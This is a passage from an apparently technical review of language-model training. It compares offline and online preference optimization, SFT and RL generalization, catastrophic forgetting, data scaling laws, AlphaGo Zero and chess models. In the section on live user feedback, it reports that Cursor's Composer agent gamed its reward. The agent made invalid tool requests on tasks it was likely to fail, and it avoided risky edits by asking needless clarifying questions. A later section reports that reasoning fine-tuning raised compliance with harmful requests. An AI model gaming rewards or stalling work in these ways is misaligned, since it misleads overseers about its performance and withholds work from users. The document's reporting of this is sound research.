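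They then measured how much a separate preference model helps without new samples. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the fixed dataset and runs DPO on the same pairs, but replaces the all-or-nothing labels with softer targets based on the preference model's probabilities. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers before each round and the preference model labels them. They used all three methods to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on simulated human judgments. The table shows the average win rate against the base model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset.

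| Method | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With accurate labels, the separate judge closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new outputs, so sampling could have added at most the other half. When 45% of the labels were flipped, sampling made the policy far worse, presumably because each round trained it further on a bad judge's mistakes.

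### Removing the gap between judging and writing

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the comparisons. Such short summaries take hardly any planning, and knowing how good each one is almost amounts to knowing what to write. In this setting, a round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

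They then made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward, which counts how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. To score a summary by ROUGE-L, a reward model effectively has to have learned the reference text, and a model that has learned the text could write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement here. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

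Both results matched the predictions, but other explanations fit them too. A post has so few sensible two-word summaries that a fixed dataset may cover most of them, in which case Song and colleagues' theory also predicts no advantage from sampling. A reward model that must infer the reference text probably scores new summaries inaccurately, so sampling would help little under almost any theory.

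The explanation also implies that online training should lose its advantage once there are enough comparisons for the policy to learn everything from them directly. Swamy and colleagues did not observe this, and they infer that summarization would need far more comparisons than their dataset contains.

### How often to renew the samples

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of sampling fresh outputs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers in every run, but varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated those answers to the latest parameters. In all runs, a program checked the answers to mathematics problems and a reward model scored the answers to chat prompts. Chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

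| Method | Model that writes the answers is updated | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

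Renewal made a large difference, especially in chat, but doing it at every step had little added benefit. On the mathematics problems, the differences among the runs with renewal were about as large as the measurement error. Updating every 100 steps made chat training too unstable, probably because those runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps.

These runs complement the experiment by Swamy and colleagues. Here the offline run used the model's own answers and the same judge, as the online run did, so neither the source of the answers nor the choice of judge can explain why the offline run did worse. A separate judge seems to help even on fixed outputs, and it helps more when it can keep evaluating the policy's current outputs.

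Training on freshly sampled outputs doesn't always work better. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using an existing reward model to score its answers. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. They suggest that online training creates a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases.

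Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model for chat, so using one doesn't by itself make online training fail. In the Danish experiment, the online method used only 16 candidate answers per prompt, compared with 64 for the offline method. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

They also tested whether it matters who wrote the answers, by training EuroLLM-9B on answer pairs from a smaller model. Training on all seven languages together produced an average gain of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when EuroLLM-9B trained on its own answers. Both gains are small, and most of the tests covered skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, which preference training may do little to improve.

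### Models as their own judges

If judging is easier than writing, a model might improve by judging its own work, without any human comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried this with short stories. They first had Qwen models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick a winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to randomly drawn ones. The advantage grew with the number of stories per prompt and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

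Motwani and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement from self-selection. This definition is weaker than Swamy and colleagues' idea, because any judge that chooses somewhat better than chance would produce an improvement, even if judging were no easier to learn than generating.

A frozen copy of the starting model compared each new story with the others in its group on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The reward was the share of comparisons the story won. Training on one criterion eventually made the stories worse overall, so the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. The trained model's win rate against the starting model rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories 70.5% of the time.

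Larger models are better at both judging and using feedback, so the trend doesn't show which matters more. New samples alone were also not enough. On the FictionBench writing test, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a 73.9% win rate with the full method, but only 57.5% when the judge scored each new story against all the criteria at once.

### Feedback from live users

Sampling new outputs does add human information when real users react to each one. A large-scale example is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes its training. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and users either accepted or rejected the suggestions it showed.

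In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. As with the rewards for answering "I don't know", these numbers set a threshold: the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

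The policy gradient requires samples from the current policy, so Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming both models had the same number of opportunities to make them. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

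A separate filter could do something similar. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small statistical model to hide unpromising suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted to change what the model suggests instead of filtering its suggestions afterwards, but they don't report a comparison between the two approaches.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company also began to optimize for how much of the accepted code users kept.

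Cursor later extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours, including regression checks before each release. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

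Live feedback didn't prevent Composer from exploiting flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor then counted these requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

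## Effects on new tasks and on old abilities

Most of the comparisons so far tested a model on the kind of task it had trained on. Developers also want training to improve the model on tasks that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution generalization) and to preserve the abilities it already had. Losing those abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. The evidence that RL forgets less than SFT is stronger than the evidence that it generalizes better, though RL has a reputation for both.

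### A card game with a changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) popularized the claim about generalization. The paper used two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated this rule. In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

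Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT. From that shared starting point they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The scores under the changed rules were:

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
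| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The card scores count solved games, and the navigation scores count correct single steps.)

RL also worked better on unfamiliar images. After training on routes in New York, the RL model completed 77.8% of routes in other cities, up from 16.7%, while SFT lowered the figure to 11.1%.

In the card game with changed rules, RL raised the score by only 3 to 3.5 points, and more than half of its lead over SFT came from SFT making the model worse. RL's gain also depended on a checking program that reported errors in the model's answer and let it try again. In a separate experiment with the text version, Chu and colleagues found that RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

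Without some SFT first, every RL run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from an overtrained SFT model, which kept applying the old rule.

### What the demonstrations left out

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and blamed the demonstrations. Each demonstration gave only a final answer, and every prompt stated the same rule, so a model could score perfectly in training without reading the rule.

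To check this, they stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama 3.1 8B got 68% in this rigged test, close to its 71% on the ordinary game. When the scoring followed the prompt, it got 0%. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the instruction. (Qwen2.5-7B got only 1% in the rigged test, so its failures must have had another cause.)

Lin and colleagues then changed the demonstrations in two ways: they varied the rule from one prompt to the next, and they added worked reasoning. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

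| Training | Original rule | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rule during training was enough when the face cards counted as 5, but not when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test. That test also requires arithmetic with numbers missing from the training games, and success on it depended on worked reasoning. RL still did best on games with five cards.

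In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, SFT with both changes beat RL on every test. But the RL version of Llama was a weak baseline, solving only 43% of even the ordinary puzzles.

The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. Their experiment shows that likelihood training can pass on a general procedure, but RL helped produce that procedure.

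### Longer training and more answers

SFT can also look worse than it is if training stops early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better in some other subjects, and worse at following instructions, as one would expect from Chu and colleagues' findings.

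Over eight passes, however, scores on several other kinds of task fell at first and then rose above their starting level. Overall, accuracy went from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Repetition seems to help. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over about 20,000.

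The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, programming accuracy fell to 20.4%. Training on worked reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game that doesn't involve programming, raised it to 43.8%. The model may carry over habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse after training on the same mathematics data, so this kind of transfer seems to need a capable starting model.

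After training on long mathematical reasoning, the models also complied with harmful requests more often. Rule-based detectors found self-justifications, such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of the trained model's responses to such requests. The figure was 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same model, questions and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT also had a larger model's answers to learn from.

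A fairer comparison would also match the amount of data. RL usually samples several answers to each question, while an SFT dataset often has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO with eight answers per question raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question scored lower than GRPO, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model.

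The researchers then ran SFT on as many correct answers as GRPO had sampled, about 39,000, and most of the gap disappeared. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match GRPO's total number of attempts, SFT matched RL. Incorrect answers may help because they can still contain many correct steps. The best dataset of this size took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it generalized better than RL.

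Hou and colleagues attribute this to the variety of methods in the answers. They had another model label the methods and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often outside mathematics.

They also analyse a one-layer network in which RL learns every correct answer equally well, while SFT does poorly on those that are rare in its data. But in their network, all the correct answers start out equally likely. In the earlier three-answer example, B started out more likely than C and RL widened the difference, so the analysis may overstate how much variety RL preserves.

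Some of the measured differences may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on single answers from Qwen3-14B 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% score suggests that the scoring software couldn't read many of that model's answers. Hou and colleagues include this test in their average.

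Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose a different explanation for models that handle images: RL implicitly favours training examples of medium difficulty. GRPO would do this because it makes no update when all eight attempts at a question get the same reward. That happens 92% of the time if the model has a 1% chance of solving the question on each attempt, but less than 1% of the time if it has a 50% chance. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the questions that RL never solved also helped SFT generalize.

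SFT on narrow or scarce demonstrations generalizes worse than RL, but SFT can match RL when the demonstrations are good enough. In two of these studies, however, an RL-trained model wrote most or all of the best demonstrations.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between the two that each method could reach.

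RL raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed scores on unrelated tests. SFT also improved performance on the new task, but it substantially lowered scores on the unrelated tests, most of all in the mathematics experiment.

The best predictor of how much a model's old abilities declined was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore measure it without a list of everything the model could do before.

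They tested the relationship most thoroughly on a very small network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A single curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

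RL differs from SFT in two ways that could keep the divergence small: it trains on the model's own outputs, and it pushes down wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| Model's own current outputs | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

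Both methods in the bottom row caused little forgetting, and both in the top row caused much more. The difference therefore came from using on-policy data, at least on this task. Lai and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that RL causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to how RL weights the answers.

### The nearest of many solutions

The reason on-policy training stays close to the original model is that most tasks have many solutions. In the three-answer example with B and C both right, any split between B and C is a perfect policy, but some splits are much closer than others to the starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Here are three that answer correctly 99% of the time, with divergences in nats:

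| Policy | A | B | C | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest possible | 0.010 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| RL in very small steps | 0.010 | 0.924 | 0.066 | 1.34 | 2.71 |
| SFT on C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 2.23 | 3.93 |

The nearest policy keeps B twice as likely as C, as in the original model. RL ends up fairly close to this policy because it can only reweight answers the model already gives. SFT moves the model toward whatever the demonstrations contain, in this case an answer it rarely gave.

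Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the perfect policy with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. They treat training as two repeated steps. The first discards wrong answers and keeps right ones in their current proportions, which gives the perfect distribution nearest to the current policy. The second fits the policy to that distribution.

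The proof assumes that the policies form a mathematically convenient family, that the family includes a perfect policy, and that the errors in the second step have a finite sum. Neural networks don't generally meet the first condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary RL also takes one small step towards the filtered answers instead of fitting them fully, which is why the second row of the table doesn't reach the optimum. The theorem and the forgetting experiments use opposite directions of the KL divergence. In this example both directions rank the three policies in the same order, and in the digit experiment the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well as the other, explaining 93% of the variation.

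If forgetting depends on distance, SFT should cause as little forgetting as RL when its demonstrations come from a nearby solution. In the three-answer example, such a dataset would have two Bs for every C. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the nearest solution exactly, and SFT on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. Zhang, Gai and colleagues had similarly found that SFT on an RL-trained teacher's answers caused about as little forgetting as on-policy distillation.

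### Renewing the demonstrations

Nobody can calculate the nearest solution for a language model, but a developer can sample from the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how recent those samples have to be. They took Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, and trained each on one of three tasks: more difficult instructions, general knowledge questions, or Countdown. They measured the average change in performance across the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

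The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with wrong answers removed. For the two larger students, the changes in percentage points were:

| Student and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
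| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on instructions. Plain REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

These results seem to conflict with the usual account of the two KL divergences. RL minimizes the reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, so one might expect it to abandon old abilities in favour of the new task. Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. Minimizing the forward KL then lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, and minimizing the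 reverse KL lost 0.70, as the usual account predicts.

The result was different when the policy had two bell curves, one already in the old position. Training with the reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost untouched. Training with the forward KL stretched the second curve and then took probability from the first to cover the new data, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two curves because it has many abilities. But when the second curve started further from its target, the policy began to lose old knowledge under the reverse KL too.

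The simulation is helpful, but it puts old and new knowledge into one distribution. In a real model, they mostly concern different prompts, and the simulation doesn't explain why training on Countdown should affect answers about safety. Chen and colleagues say that a theoretical account is still missing.

Their most useful experiments test whether samples need to be renewed during training. In one version of SFT, they sampled five answers to each question from the original model before training and kept the correct ones. By the geometric argument, this should be nearly ideal, since those answers are samples from the nearest solution. Yet after training on knowledge questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its KL divergence from the original model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

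So the target was close to the original model, but training moved the model far from where it started. This was probably because the file held only a few answers per question and the model trained on them repeatedly at a high learning rate. A lower rate reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less, even with more passes over the data. Thinking Machines had a similar problem when it ran SFT on a model's own answers.

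Chen and colleagues then sampled new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. They tested this on two Qwen models, using instructions and knowledge questions. The models became at least about as accurate as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. The loss was still the ordinary SFT loss, so sampling new answers once per pass was enough by itself to recover much of RL's advantage.

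Their measurements agree only partly with the rule that forgetting follows the KL divergence. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, accounting for about 27% of the variation. The divergence separates GRPO from SFT well, but it doesn't reliably rank different kinds of SFT. On the knowledge questions, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence than training it on its own (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). There is also no single threshold for all tasks, since GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the same model without any forgetting.

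### How far the forgetting results reach

All of these models are small by current standards. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT part of their chemistry experiment with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off, but they didn't report RL results at those sizes. Each model also trained on a single narrow task. Developers can protect old abilities by mixing in other data, as Thinking Machines did when it added chat examples to its company documents.

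The demonstrations may also have put SFT at a disadvantage. For mathematics and chemistry, Shenfeld and colleagues used one answer per question from a much stronger model, the kind of dataset that generalized poorly in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Most SFT runs in both forgetting studies lasted one or two passes over the data, and may have ended before lost abilities could recover. Ren and colleagues saw instruction following get worse early in training and recover later, but their models had only been pretrained, so a model that has already learned to follow instructions may not recover in the same way.

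A model can score lower on a test and still have the ability being tested. After SFT on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after RL it was 42.0%. A fall to exactly zero probably means that the model was answering everything in the style of the new task, rather than that it had lost all its knowledge. On-policy distillation can restore much of what such training suppresses, as the experiment with company documents showed. But SFT seems to change more than style. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training on a new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had learned the new task about equally well.

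## How far learning from fixed data scales

The comparisons so far tested different ways to train on a given dataset. Whether developers can keep improving models by collecting more data is a separate question. People who doubt that they can usually give one of three reasons: the world will run out of text, a model can't outperform the people it copies, or predicting text more accurately no longer makes models much more capable.

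### Diminishing returns from more text

Developers can forecast a pretrained model's loss fairly accurately from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The formulas they use are called scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

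Here $L$ is the loss in nats per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It estimates the entropy of the text itself, which is above zero because earlier words don't fully determine the next one. For example, nobody can tell from "I had lunch with" whose name comes next.

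Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For a model so large that the second term is negligible, more text has these effects:

| Training tokens | Loss | Perplexity | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.869 | 6.48 | |
| 10 trillion | 1.784 | 5.95 | 0.085 |
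| 100 trillion | 1.739 | 5.69 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 trillion | 1.716 | 5.56 | 0.023 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 5.42 | |

Each tenfold increase in data removes about 48% of the remaining data term. The exact constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data from the same experiments and got an irreducible term of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37, with which a tenfold increase removes 57%.

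These small gains are per token, so they compound over a whole text. An improvement of 0.023 nats per token makes a typical 1,000-token text about ten billion times as probable. The formula doesn't measure how useful such an improvement is to a user.

### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, they would match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

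That window has now opened, but the models with published token counts were trained on far less text than the limit. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, which is 12% of the central estimate. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are 8%, even counting repeated text. These comparisons are rough because the datasets also contain code and some text written by models. The developers of the largest closed models don't publish token counts.

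Beam's developers repeated text even though far more was available, which suggests that they preferred training on good text twice to adding worse text. So the supply of text worth using may be much smaller than 300 trillion tokens. But the formula above implies that training on all 300 trillion tokens instead of 24 trillion would reduce a very large model's loss by only about 0.04 nats per token.

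### Getting more from the same text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. The benefit of further repetition eventually fell to nothing.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss can go when text is scarce but computation is unlimited. The researchers used only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, training for more passes or adding parameters eventually made the models overfit. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, prevented this, and the best strength was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models always did better, and the loss followed a curve regular enough to estimate its limit for an infinitely large model.

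Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered that limit further. The best combination matched what the baseline would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. Kim and colleagues also distilled a group of models into a single model an eighth of the group's total size that kept 83% of the benefit, so a developer doesn't have to run the whole group for every user.

A dataset of 200 million tokens is over a million times smaller than the estimated stock, so applying these results to frontier models requires extrapolating a long way. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that the advantage persists with more data.

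Models can also write new training text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that if each generation of models trains mainly on the previous generation's outputs, rare content gradually disappears and the models get worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that adding generated text to the original human data, instead of replacing it, prevents the collapse. A shortage of human text therefore makes pretraining more expensive and complicated, but it doesn't set a fixed date on which progress stops.

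### Learning Go from people and from self-play

More text doesn't help a model improve if nobody has written anything better than what it has already learned from. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server.

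A Go network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, and a self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-taught player had beaten the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, still fewer than the network trained on human games.

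A developer who judged these networks by the probability they assigned to the moves in human games would have picked the weaker player. Professionals make mistakes, and a network that plays better than they do will choose different moves more often.

AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by imitation, though, so its success isn't a case of RL beating likelihood training. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 simulated continuations, and training raised the probability of the moves this search favoured. The loss for moves was cross-entropy, as in SFT, but unlike the examples in a fixed dataset, the moves being imitated kept improving. The network combined with search plays better than the network alone, so the search always provided something slightly better to imitate, and each improvement in the network improved the next search. The program could also determine the winner of every game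 just by applying the rules. It played 4.9 million games in those three days.

The limit in this experiment therefore came from the fixed source of the moves and not from the loss function.

### Playing better than any of the demonstrators

A model trained on a fixed dataset can outperform even the best player in that dataset. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games between players rated up to 1,300. When they set the temperature close to zero, so that the models almost always chose their most probable move, both played at a level of about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available points against them.

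The explanation is that weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six bad ones. A model that matches the players gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. If it samples from these probabilities, it plays no better than the average player. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, which raises the best move to 73%. At a temperature of 0.25 it gets 98%. In effect, the model takes a vote among thousands of players, and the vote is more reliable than any one of them. (A chess move is a single short choice, so this avoids the problem that made the most probable translation an empty one.)

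The vote fails when too many players make the same mistake. If 45% of them make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the model at low temperature makes that mistake every time. The players also have to differ enough from one another. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not clearly outplay those players, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the players' moves.

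A model can also outdo its sources by combining them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen besides averaging out errors. In one, different people are expert in different areas, and the model learns whom to imitate on each question. In the other, the model combines skills that no single person in the data has together. Pretraining text has plenty of both kinds of variety, which can make a model better than any one writer on most subjects but doesn't give it a way to discover errors that nearly everyone makes.

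### When checking scales better than copying

A learner that can have its attempts checked may be able to avoid this. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches mathematically in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. One learner clones correct solutions written by an expert. The other samples solutions from the base model, finds out how good each one is, fits a verifier to the results, and trains against it. Both get the same number of examples.

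If the number of examples grows in proportion to the maximum solution length $H$, the second learner's advantage grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling both doubles the guaranteed advantage.

The proof needs two conditions. First, correct solutions from the base model must vary a lot, for instance in length or style, so that the cloner uses its examples to learn variation that doesn't affect whether a solution is right. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of writing solutions much better than its own average, because otherwise there are no such solutions for the verifier to identify. Setlur and colleagues give evidence that language models meet both conditions on mathematics problems. In their experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, methods with a verifier made better use of longer answers.

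The result doesn't necessarily contradict Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation, which didn't depend on length, because the assumptions differ. Setlur and colleagues' reward depends partly on how early a solution reaches the right answer, so the maximum reward grows with $H$. They also allow experts that choose at random, for which Foster and colleagues' guarantee is weaker. If only the final answer counts and the student can represent the teacher, cloning may still do as well, as it did in Zhang, Gai and colleagues' experiments.

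### The argument for learning from experience

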